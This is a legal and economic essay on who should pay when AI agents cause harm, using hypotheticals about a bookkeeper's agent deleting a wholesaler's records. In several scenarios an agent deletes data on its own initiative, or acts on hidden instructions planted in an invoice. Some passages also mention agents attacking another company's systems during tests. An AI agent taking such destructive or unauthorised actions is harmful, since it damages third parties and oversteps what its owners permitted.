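The economist Steven Shavell set out the main argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The risk of accidents depends on how carefully people act and on how much they do, and negligence law addresses the first. A driver who always drives carefully pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so he has no financial reason to count them when deciding whether to make another trip. Under strict liability he pays for those accidents too, so he has a reason both to drive carefully and to skip trips that aren't worth their risk.

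For the bookkeeper, connecting the agent to another supplier's system is like taking another trip. In the earlier example, precautions costing $300 a year left a 0.5% yearly chance of a $200,000 loss, or $1,000 in expected losses. Suppose she takes those precautions and can connect the agent to up to four suppliers, each with that same remaining risk. Each added supplier saves her less time than the one before, because she starts with the supplier that causes her the most work.

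| Supplier | Worth to her per year | Expected loss to the supplier | Connected under negligence? | Connected under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2,500 | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $1,600 | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | $900 | $1,000 | Yes | No |
| Fourth | $400 | $1,000 | Yes | No |

Under negligence she connects all four, because a careful owner never pays for the harm. She gains $5,400, and after subtracting $4,000 in expected losses and $300 for precautions, the overall benefit is $1,100. Under strict liability she connects only two. Her gain falls to $4,100, but the expected losses fall to $2,000, so after the same $300 for precautions, the overall benefit is $1,800.

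In theory a court could reach the same result by holding that she was careless to connect the third supplier. But it would have to know what each connection was worth to her, and courts seldom look into that. In a car accident case, for example, they consider how someone drove but hardly ever whether the trip was worth making.

The advantage disappears if she can't pay. With only $20,000 to lose, she would expect strict liability to cost her about $100 a year for each supplier (0.5% of $20,000), and she would connect all four anyway. The advantage also disappears if care removes nearly all the risk, because little is left for her to take into account and strict liability would merely move the loss from the supplier to her.

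A frontier developer fits the argument better. It has money, it decides how many dangerous tests to run and on what scale, and outsiders can hardly tell which were worth running. Suppose a test is worth $2 million to the company and, after every reasonable precaution, leaves a 1% chance of a $300 million loss to others. The expected loss is $3 million. The company would run the test under a negligence rule, but under strict liability it would cancel the test, shrink it or pay for better isolation than a court would have demanded.

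Shavell's argument can also favour defendants, because a victim who can always recover has no reason to limit its own activity. The wholesaler decides how many outsiders get a login that can delete its records, and it might issue more under strict liability. A defence based on the victim's carelessness would make the wholesaler issue each login carefully, but it might still issue too many. If the wholesaler's choices affect the risk more than the bookkeeper's do, negligence is the better rule between them. Hugging Face had no comparable choice about OpenAI's tests.

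### Weil's gap and Calo's prediction

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity.

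Under the federal hacking law, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to current law for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it did not know. Earlier incidents are persuasive evidence that a company knew what its agents could do, but weaker evidence that it knew about a particular break-in.

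Weil's claim about crimes is well supported, but the gap in compensation is smaller than the quotation suggests. A victim can still sue a careless developer, deployer or owner for negligence. Nobody is liable when all of them took reasonable care, when the victim can't prove which of them didn't, or when negligence law doesn't cover the loss. Strict liability would solve the first problem. It would solve the second only if the rule specified in advance which party is liable, and the third only if the legislature also extended it to lost data and money.

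Ryan Calo predicts that courts will not impose strict liability on the makers of useful AI. Section 520 gives his prediction some support because it lets a judge weigh an activity's value to the community. Section 20 does not list that factor, so in states that follow this newer test, his prediction depends more on judges' general caution, which is considerable. Calo told Axios that even without strict liability, negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

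This is probably right as a forecast. It is a weaker argument about what the law should be, because the value a useful activity creates can cover the cost of the harm it does.

People who want strict liability disagree about who should bear it. Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to carry the main responsibility, and that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an online forum, would put liability on whoever runs the model, whether that is an AI company running its own model or a private individual running an open model on a laptop. The bookkeeper's hosting company would probably count as the deployer, which would help the wholesaler. Someone harmed by a hobbyist's agent could sue the hobbyist, who may have no money to pay damages.

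The post also proposes criminal liability, as if the deployer had done the act itself. One commenter objected that a dog's owner should pay for a victim's stitches, but nobody would treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The objection is sound, and the animal cases support only the duty to pay. Another commenter made a better argument for strict liability. A company that studies a risk and then releases the model creates evidence that could be used against it in a negligence case, so it may prefer not to study the risk. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it studied the risk, so it gains by finding out.

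### Whether it would discourage useful work

The common objection is that heavier liability will slow American AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that two bills from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would set back AI and the economy. One of them, the AI LEAD Act, would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care. If that rule is too heavy, strict liability is worse, because it doesn't require a failure of care. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

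A summary of the AI LEAD Act published by the Senate Judiciary Committee replies that liability leaves companies free to innovate and to choose how they build their systems, while giving them a reason to make products safe as well as competitive. Shavell's argument supports a stronger reply, that strict liability stops only projects whose expected harm exceeds their value to the company, and which were worth pursuing only because strangers bore that harm.

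That reply fails when much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the test worth $2 million to the company would also give the rest of the world $4 million of knowledge about defending computers. Its total value would be $6 million against $3 million of expected harm, yet a strictly liable company would cancel it. Safety research and free software often benefit others in this way. It is better to pay for that research directly, or to exempt volunteers, than to exempt every commercial developer. But a legislature that adopts strict liability without doing either will deter some useful work.

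LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended a compromise to senators: strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. Because the rule would cover only the worst harms, it would leave most software businesses alone and give the wholesaler nothing.

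### Two proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law would work better than regulation. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents at once and "remedy any and all harm", Eastland reports.

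Bessent's sentence sounds like strict liability. But existing law mostly requires fault or a defect, so a preference for existing law doesn't settle whether anyone should pay without fault. Other federal proposals lean against strict liability. One policy framework, which The Fulcrum summarises, would protect developers when a third party misuses their tools and avoid open-ended liability. Under that rule, the wholesaler might be unable to sue the developer after a takeover.

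Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, propose the AI Agent Accountability Act, which keeps a fault requirement. 葉 reports that it would amend the federal hacking law and impose civil and criminal liability. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator (whoever runs the agent) would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan a little differently, as liability for companies that recklessly design agents and users who recklessly deploy them.

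Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care.

| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|
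| Who would pay | Developers and operators | Developers |
| Fault | Required | Not required of the developer |
| Harm | Hacking by AI agents | Harm to third parties |
| A merely careless owner | Probably not liable under the bill | Not the draft's target |

Neither proposal is aimed at someone like the bookkeeper. Leaving a control page open is careless, but it is not the same as knowing that the agent will hack somebody, and she would be reckless only if she had recognised a serious risk and ignored it. If she had seen the agent break into another firm's system in August and left it running, the Hawley-Murphy bill might apply to her. Otherwise, the wholesaler could still sue her for negligence under state law, unless the final text of either measure displaced those claims.

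The Hawley-Murphy bill could help the wholesaler in one way, because the hacking law defines damage to include impairing the integrity or availability of data, which would avoid the argument over whether records are property. But that law now bars civil claims for negligent software design, so the bill would have to override the bar to reach careless developers. The wholesaler would also have to show that the deletion was hacking. An intruder who breaks in and erases records has plainly hacked, though the developer would blame the intruder rather than the agent. If the agent erases records on its own initiative, through a login that allowed deletion, that may not be hacking.

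Under the CLAIM Act draft, the wholesaler would not have to prove that the developer was careless. It would probably still have to show that the AI caused the loss, which is harder after a takeover than when the agent acted on its own initiative. The developer's share of the loss would depend heavily on how the final wording treats a careless owner. If the developer owed less because the bookkeeper left the control page open, the wholesaler might have to collect part of the loss from her, and she cannot pay. If the developer owed the full amount, it would be paying for her carelessness as well as for its own product, and would have a strong reason to close the page by default.

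Neither measure appears to have become law by early December 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced their bill, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

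## Divide the loss

If the wholesaler proves that several parties are liable for its erased records, a jury must divide responsibility for the $200,000 among them. State law determines who bears any part that the wholesaler cannot collect. That part can matter more to the wholesaler than the jury's exact figures, because intruders are hard to find and the bookkeeper has little money.

### How states share out a loss

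Under comparative fault, the jury assigns a percentage of responsibility to everyone who contributed to the loss, including the claimant. If the jury put 10% on the wholesaler for issuing a login that could delete records, the award would fall to $180,000. A Florida claimant who is more than 50% at fault recovers nothing, according to the statute in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026). In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, almost any carelessness by the claimant defeats a negligence claim.

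States also differ on how the claimant collects. Under several-only liability, each liable party pays only its own percentage of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the claimant may collect the whole loss from any one liable party, which can then usually claim contribution from the others for their shares. Indemnity shifts the whole loss from one party to another.

*Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer last updated in June 2026, counts 14 states with several-only liability, seven with full joint and several liability and 29 with a mixture. Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* counts 15 jurisdictions with full joint and several liability, so the totals depend on how one classifies the mixed states.

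California, one of the mixed states, applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as the cost of rebuilding records, but not to pain and suffering. Minnesota applies it only to certain defendants, including anyone more than 50% at fault and anyone who commits an intentional tort, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Apportionment of Damages*.

The seven states with the full joint rule include all four in which the claimant's own carelessness defeats the claim. In Virginia, for example, the wholesaler could collect its full loss from whichever defendant had money, but it would get nothing if the jury thought that handing out that login was even slightly careless.

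### When nobody finds the intruder

Suppose the jury in the takeover case assigns 60% of the fault to the intruder, 20% to the bookkeeper, 15% to the developer of the agent software and 5% to the hosting company. These percentages and all later ones are invented.

| | Share of fault | Pays under several-only liability | Bears under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, never found | 60% | $0 | $0 |
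| Bookkeeper | 20% | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer | 15% | $30,000 | $75,000 |
| Hosting company | 5% | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Wholesaler collects | | $80,000 | $200,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the wholesaler would probably collect the whole $200,000 from the developer, the defendant with the most money. The developer would then claim contribution from the other two careless parties. The three would split the intruder's unpaid $120,000 in proportion to their own shares of fault, 20 to 15 to 5, so the bookkeeper would bear half the total loss.

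These figures assume the bookkeeper can pay. If she has only $20,000, the wholesaler collects $60,000 under several-only liability. Under the joint rule it still collects everything, and the developer and the host make up what she can't pay.

The developer also needs a right to contribution, which would let it recover part of the loss from the bookkeeper. Alabama generally does not allow contribution between wrongdoers, as Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer note. If the wholesaler sued only the developer there, the developer would bear the whole loss, even if the jury thought the bookkeeper more careless.

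### Whether a careless party pays the criminal's share

Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* would protect the wholesaler even in a state that otherwise uses several-only liability. Under it, anyone liable for "failure to protect the other from the specific risk of an intentional tort" owes the criminal's share as well as their own. The bookkeeper would owe her $40,000 and the intruder's $120,000, but not the shares of the developer or the host. If the host had supplied the agent with an open control page, it could owe $130,000 with only 5% of the fault.

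The rule exists because the careless party should have guarded against the very crime that occurred. If an owner could subtract the intruder's share of the loss, she would owe less when the intruder was more to blame.

Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have refused, on similar reasoning, to let a careless party reduce its share of the loss by blaming a crime it should have prevented. Indiana's Supreme Court rejected § 14 in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013). A former employee had killed a motel guest, and the jury put 97% of the fault on the killer and 2% on the motel's owner. The owner therefore owed about $41,000 of a loss the jury valued at $2.07 million.

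The Indiana judges relied on a statute that requires juries to count intentional acts along with careless ones. They noted that Indiana bars contribution, so an owner who paid the killer's share could not recover it from him. Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota also compare the two kinds of fault and generally make each party pay only its own share. The Colorado Supreme Court and, in *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), the Utah Supreme Court read their states' statutes as requiring juries to divide fault between careless and intentional wrongdoers.

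A jury may assign more fault to the careless party than to the attacker. Indiana's Supreme Court upheld such a verdict against a business in *Paragon Family Restaurant v. Bartolini* (2003), because the jury could have found that the attack would not have happened if the business had kept the attacker out. A wholesaler in Indiana could make the same argument about an open control page.

The result may also depend on whether the jury counts several criminals as one party or as many. Justia's *Blazovic v. Andrich* describes a New Jersey appeals court that treated a group of attackers as one party and split the fault equally between them and the business where the attack happened. If one intruder breaks into the bookkeeper's agent and sells the access to another, the defendants will want each intruder to get a separate share of the fault, while the wholesaler will want one share for both.

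Georgia has moved towards protecting businesses. Under a 2025 statute on crimes committed on someone's property, a verdict is presumed unreasonable if it assigns the criminals less fault than everyone else combined, according to *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes* by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that worked on the bill. Jones Day's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* (2025) describes this as a presumption that most of the fault belongs to the third party, meaning the criminal. If Georgia extended the rule to AI agents, a victim could usually collect no more than half the loss when the intruder had disappeared.

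Florida changed its law in 2023, but only for property. The Florida Senate's *Premises liability for criminal acts of third parties* (2025) requires juries to consider the criminal's fault in suits against the owners and operators of commercial or real property. The bookkeeper's case involves an AI agent rather than premises, so the older Florida rule would probably still apply to her. She might have to pay for the whole intrusion, even though a motel that left its back door open could share the blame with a robber.

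The argument for § 14 is strong in a takeover because the precaution matches the crime so closely. The rule would also apply to the person who planted the line in the invoice, if the defendant's fault was failing to guard against planted instructions. But it makes a small mistake very expensive. A judge who thinks that too harsh might hold that the bookkeeper owed no duty at all, much as Traynor did for Mary Stanley, and the wholesaler would then get nothing from the bookkeeper.

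### When the owner has only $20,000

No criminal is involved when the agent acts on its own initiative. Suppose the jury puts 40% of the fault on the bookkeeper, 45% on the developer and 15% on the host, and the bookkeeper has $20,000.

| | Share of fault | Owes | Pays under several-only liability | Bears if the others cover the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 40% | $80,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
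| Developer | 45% | $90,000 | $90,000 | $135,000 |
| Hosting company | 15% | $30,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Wholesaler collects | | | $140,000 | $200,000 |

The wholesaler bears the bookkeeper's $60,000 shortfall under several-only liability. Under joint and several liability with reallocation, the developer and the host cover it in the ratio 45 to 15, so the developer pays $45,000 more and the host pays $15,000 more.

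In Minnesota, the wholesaler would probably collect only $140,000. The state's statute requires courts to reallocate a share that nobody can collect, but the Minnesota Supreme Court limited that rule in *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud* (2014). Foley Mansfield's *Minnesota Supreme Court Confirms Reallocation of Damages* quotes the court's holding that a party who is only severally liable cannot be made to pay more than its own share. The diocese was exactly 50% at fault, and the statute requires more than 50% for joint liability.

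None of the three defendants passes that threshold here. If the jury instead put 51% on the developer and 9% on the host, the developer would be liable for the whole award. That shift of six percentage points from the host to the developer would be worth $60,000 to the wholesaler.

Under a separate Minnesota rule for products, a court could reallocate a bankrupt host's share to others in the chain that made and distributed the agent, such as the developer. The bookkeeper is a customer and not part of that chain, so this rule would not cover her shortfall.

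### What moves the percentages

Under Section 8 of the same Restatement, juries should consider the nature of each party's conduct, including what the party knew and intended, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm. In a case involving an AI agent, the useful evidence is about how much control each party had over the agent, what each party knew, and whether each could have prevented the loss.

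Control depends on who could change the settings. A host that locks the permissions and lets customers choose only the agent's name should take most of the blame for excessive permissions, but an owner who installed the software herself and turned off every safeguard should take most of it. Control counts for less when the party who had it didn't know the risk. If the developer had withheld test results showing that the agent sometimes deleted records to resolve mismatches, the developer's share should rise and the bookkeeper's should fall.

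A party's ability to prevent the loss counts only if it relates to the failure that caused the loss. If the agent acted on its own initiative, the open control page did not cause the loss, so it should not add to the bookkeeper's share.

A party's gain is a weaker reason to increase its share of the loss. A host that charges $50 a month is no more careless than one that charges $5, and § 8 doesn't mention profit. But gain can matter if the party saved money by taking the risk, for example if a host left out an approval step because customers on free trials found it annoying and cancelled.

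Suppose the bookkeeper had turned off the approval step after her agent deleted one of her own entries in August. A jury might then assign her 65% of the fault, the developer 25% and the host 10%. Under several-only liability, the wholesaler would collect $90,000 instead of $140,000, because more of the fault would fall on the bookkeeper, who could not pay her share. The wholesaler therefore has a reason to play down the bookkeeper's mistakes, while the developer and the host have a reason to stress them.

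Defendants can also blame people outside the lawsuit. In Florida, a defendant that does so has to identify the outsider, or describe them as specifically as practicable, and then prove at trial that the outsider was at fault. A developer that didn't make the agent keep a proper log might be unable to prove that an intruder was involved.

### Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply

Juries look back at what each party did. The law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should also consider future accidents, and put their cost on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That party will then take precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that it favours making providers liable, because users may be unable to spot a defect or change how the agent works.

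The host should answer for a takeover if the agent came with its control page open. Suppose the host has 2,000 customers and could close every page and install every update for $60,000 a year. That is $30 per customer, while the bookkeeper would spend $300 to do the same for her own agent. But if the page came closed and she opened it after a clear warning, she could have avoided the loss at no cost by leaving it closed.

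When hidden text in an invoice misleads the agent, the developer of the agent software can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The developer can block deletions after the agent reads a stranger's email, and that one change protects every owner who installs it. The AI company might make the model more resistant to hidden text, but probably at much greater cost.

It is less clear how the principle applies when the agent acts on its own initiative. The developer can build the approval step at the lowest cost, but only the bookkeeper knows that the agent is working with another firm's live records. Avoiding the loss costs least if both take precautions. Putting the entire loss on one of them weakens the other's reason to do so, which is an argument for dividing it.

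In all three versions, the wholesaler may have been the party able to prevent the loss most easily. It could have issued a read-only login in a few minutes, and a separate backup would have made the deletion a nuisance instead of a $200,000 loss. That supports giving this wholesaler a share of the fault. It does not justify leaving it to bear the whole loss, because other victims, such as a company that an intruder attacks from the bookkeeper's server, have no comparable way to protect themselves.

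The principle also assumes that the cheapest avoider will respond to the threat of paying. The intruder could have avoided the harm by staying away, but nobody can collect from an unknown criminal. Agent owners may not respond much either, because they may not know they are liable, just as many gun owners do not know about the storage laws that apply to them. A host with thousands of customers and a legal department is more likely to know about its liability.

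### Tracing responsibility through a graph

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a tool for dividing responsibility according to what happened. A court would draw each person, company and AI agent as a point, and each influence of one on another as an arrow. It would rate each arrow as heavy, moderate or light based on the goal the action gave the agent, how foreseeable the harm was, and whether the action broke or exploited a safeguard. The court would then follow the arrows through the AI agents back to people and companies.

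The paper's main example is an agent that copies protected material while preparing a market report. In this example, the developer's arrow is heavy because the developer rewarded the agent for speed over legal compliance, internal tests had revealed the copying, and the agent had only a weak filter. The user's arrow is light if they innocently asked for a report on renewable energy, but heavy if they knew about the weakness and told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

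The bookkeeper's request to resolve all mismatches would also get a light arrow. But her mistakes were in the permissions and settings, so the court would need a second arrow for the access she gave the agent. Without that arrow, a careless owner would look innocent in the graph.

Drawing the graph would help a jury see which failures were connected to the loss. In the takeover, an arrow would run from the open control page to the intruder's commands, while the missing approval step might have no effect. The graph is less useful for setting the shares. Mukherjee and Chang let a court express the weights in words or numbers but do not explain how to convert them into percentages, so a jury would still have to make much the same judgment it makes now.

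The graph also doesn't show which party could prevent the next loss most cheaply. Suppose the developer and the bookkeeper both knew about a dangerous setting, but the developer could fix it for everyone with one line of code. Both of their arrows might be heavy, but the cheapest-avoider principle would put most of the loss on the developer.

### When several agents act together

The bookkeeper's agent might pass part of the reconciliation to another company's agent, which passes the deletion to a third. Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing on a technology-law journal's website, notes that no human may have chosen this combination. She argues that the usual rules on component parts fit badly because they depend on somebody having decided which parts to put in the product. Without a record of what each agent told the next, a jury has little basis for assigning anyone a percentage.

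American law has a partial answer in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable when neither could. The wholesaler could use this rule only if it showed that every company involved had been careless. Showing that one of them must have been careless would not be enough.

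*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* expects courts to use joint and several liability when they cannot separate the causes of a harm. It warns that holding only the coordinating agent's provider liable would give the makers of the other agents no reason to improve them. Srinivasan offers legislators three options: joint and several liability, proportional shares, or a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise.

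The presumption seems the most workable option if the developer can claim contribution. The wholesaler would have one company to sue, and that company would have a strong reason to record every handover so that it could trace the loss to the agent that caused it and claim contribution. Proportional shares would be fairer in principle, but without those records the victim might collect nothing. Srinivasan would also require logs at each handover and a verifiable identity for each agent, and none of the three options would work well without them.

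### Contracts between the owner and the suppliers

The parties' contracts can change how a jury's division of the loss is finally paid. Terms of service commonly limit what a supplier owes its customer and make the customer cover claims by outsiders. Suppose the bookkeeper in the own-initiative case is replaced by an accountancy firm that bears 40% of the fault and has agreed to indemnify both the developer and the host. The wholesaler can still sue all three because it never signed the contract, but the firm may have to repay the other two, which would raise its share from $80,000 to the full $200,000.

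The same clause is nearly worthless against the self-employed bookkeeper, who has nothing left to reimburse the host once she has paid her $20,000 to the wholesaler. An indemnity therefore works best against an owner that could have paid a fair share anyway. Courts also tend to read clauses narrowly if they make a customer pay for the supplier's own carelessness, and California does not let a contract excuse a party from responsibility for fraud or wilful injury.

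*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* makes a case for letting the parties set these shares by contract. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if the law is clear and bargaining is cheap, the parties will agree to give each risk to whoever can handle it best. AI providers cannot predict every use of their agents, so they might charge customers more if they need wide permissions, or accept liability only if the customer keeps approvals on.

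This argument is persuasive for two large companies with lawyers, but much less so for the bookkeeper, who clicks "agree" on terms she cannot change. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European policy institute Interface, notes that businesses further down the supply chain often bear too much of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power. A host that can pass every claim to its customers also has less reason to close its control pages, even though it could do so more cheaply than they can.

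### Which insurance policy would pay

Insurance could pay the wholesaler, but an agent's harm may not fit clearly under any one policy. Li assigns a leak of credentials to cyber insurance and a settlement offer sent to the wrong person to professional-liability insurance, which covers mistakes in work done for clients. By that division, the bookkeeper's cyber insurer might be responsible if someone took over the agent, and her professional-liability insurer if the agent made the deletion on its own initiative. If the log doesn't show which happened, each insurer can argue that the other should pay. Ordinary business liability insurance would probably not help, because its standard wording has long excluded electronic data from the property it covers.

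Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers have been able to add to business liability policies since January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that would apply to almost any use of AI. A bookkeeper who renews her policy without noticing such an exclusion could be uninsured for the main risk of her new software.

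An owner can also lose her insurance cover if her security is worse than she told the insurer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the cyber policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, alleging that the company had misstated where it used a second login check. The company agreed to the cancellation. If the bookkeeper told her insurer that nobody could reach her systems from the internet, but her control page was open, she could lose her policy too. The wholesaler would also lose, although it played no part in her answers to the insurer.

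### Making insurance compulsory

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends requiring insurance for certain uses of AI. The paper notes that a user who misuses an AI system may have too little money for liability to deter them. Required insurance could help because the insurer would have to pay the full loss and could charge more for dangerous habits.

In the earlier example, an unsecured agent had a 2% chance each year of causing a $200,000 loss. The bookkeeper has only $20,000 to lose, so to her the risk would amount to $400 a year. An insurer that covered the full loss would have to charge her about $4,000 a year, before adding its own expenses. If she took the $300 of precautions, that charge would fall to $1,000 or less. Compulsory insurance would therefore give her a much stronger reason to secure the agent than the threat of a lawsuit does.

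That works only if the insurer can tell whether she took the precautions. It could scan for an open control page and ask for proof that automatic updates are on, but it would struggle to check every permission. Li describes the records agents leave as thin and their behaviour as unpredictable, which makes premiums hard to set. If the insurer charged everyone the same premium, she would have little reason to be careful. Weil and colleagues add that a failure in one widely used model could affect many applications at once. Thousands of policyholders might then claim in the same week, which is much harder to insure than separate accidents.

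It would be easier to require insurance from hosting companies than from owners. A host could buy one policy for all its customers and refuse to run any agent that lacks a working login. Nobody could easily check whether every hobbyist who downloads free software has insurance.

British law on self-driving cars offers a useful model. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the insured person failed to install a software update that they knew or should have known was critical to safety, the insurer must still pay an injured stranger, but the policy may let it recover the money from the insured. A similar rule for agents would get the wholesaler paid promptly and keep some pressure on owners to install updates. The act deals with road accidents, so a legislature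 would have to extend the idea to lost data.

### Three ways to split the loss

An owner-first rule would make the bookkeeper pay and leave her to claim contribution from her suppliers. She decided what the agent could do, she benefited from its work, and the wholesaler can identify her from its own access log. The rule would also stop owners from using autonomy as an excuse. Interface warns that if less control always meant less liability, users might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents, believing they would not have to pay. The main objection is that the wholesaler would recover only $20,000 of its $200,000 loss unless the bookkeeper had insurance. Owners would also pay for model faults they could neither see nor fix.

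A developer-first rule would give the wholesaler a defendant that has money and can protect thousands of people with a single change. The developer could spread the cost through its prices and claim contribution from owners who ignored warnings. EU law already takes a similar approach for the harms it covers, since a third party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim of a defective product. The best argument against the rule is that careful customers would pay for careless ones. Suppose a company has 900 customers with secured agents, each causing $1,000 of expected losses a year, and 100 with unsecured agents, each causing $4,000. If the company spread the cost equally, each customer would pay $1,300, which is $300 more than a careful customer's expected losses and $2,700 less than a careless one's. The rule could also lead volunteers who give software away to stop publishing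 it, since they have no price to raise.

Under the third approach, the split would depend on how the harm happened. If someone took over the agent, most of the loss would fall on whoever left it open, whether owner or host. If planted text misled the agent, most would fall on the developer that let it act on a stranger's words. If the agent acted on its own initiative, the owner who gave it too much power would share the loss with the developer that left out a reasonable approval step. This approach fits the cheapest-avoider principle better than either fixed order does. But the result would depend on the log, which may be missing or altered, and every defendant would have a reason to argue for a different version of events.

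Interface suggests a simpler test based on autonomy. It sorts agents into five levels. The user is mainly liable at the lowest two, responsibility starts to move to developers at the next two, and developers carry more of it at the highest. This works for an agent whose maker fixes how independent it is, but it works badly for an unsecured agent because an owner can raise its level by turning off the approval step. Applied strictly, the test would reduce the bookkeeper's share because she had removed a safeguard. Interface recognises this danger and would keep some responsibility on users at every level.

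Victims would wait less under a split that depends on the route if one party were required to pay them first. The host or its insurer could pay the wholesaler within weeks, then argue with the bookkeeper and the developer over whether the log shows that a stranger, an invoice or the agent itself started the deletion. If the agent ran on the bookkeeper's laptop, though, there would be no host, and a legislature would have to decide whether the developer or a compensation fund pays first.
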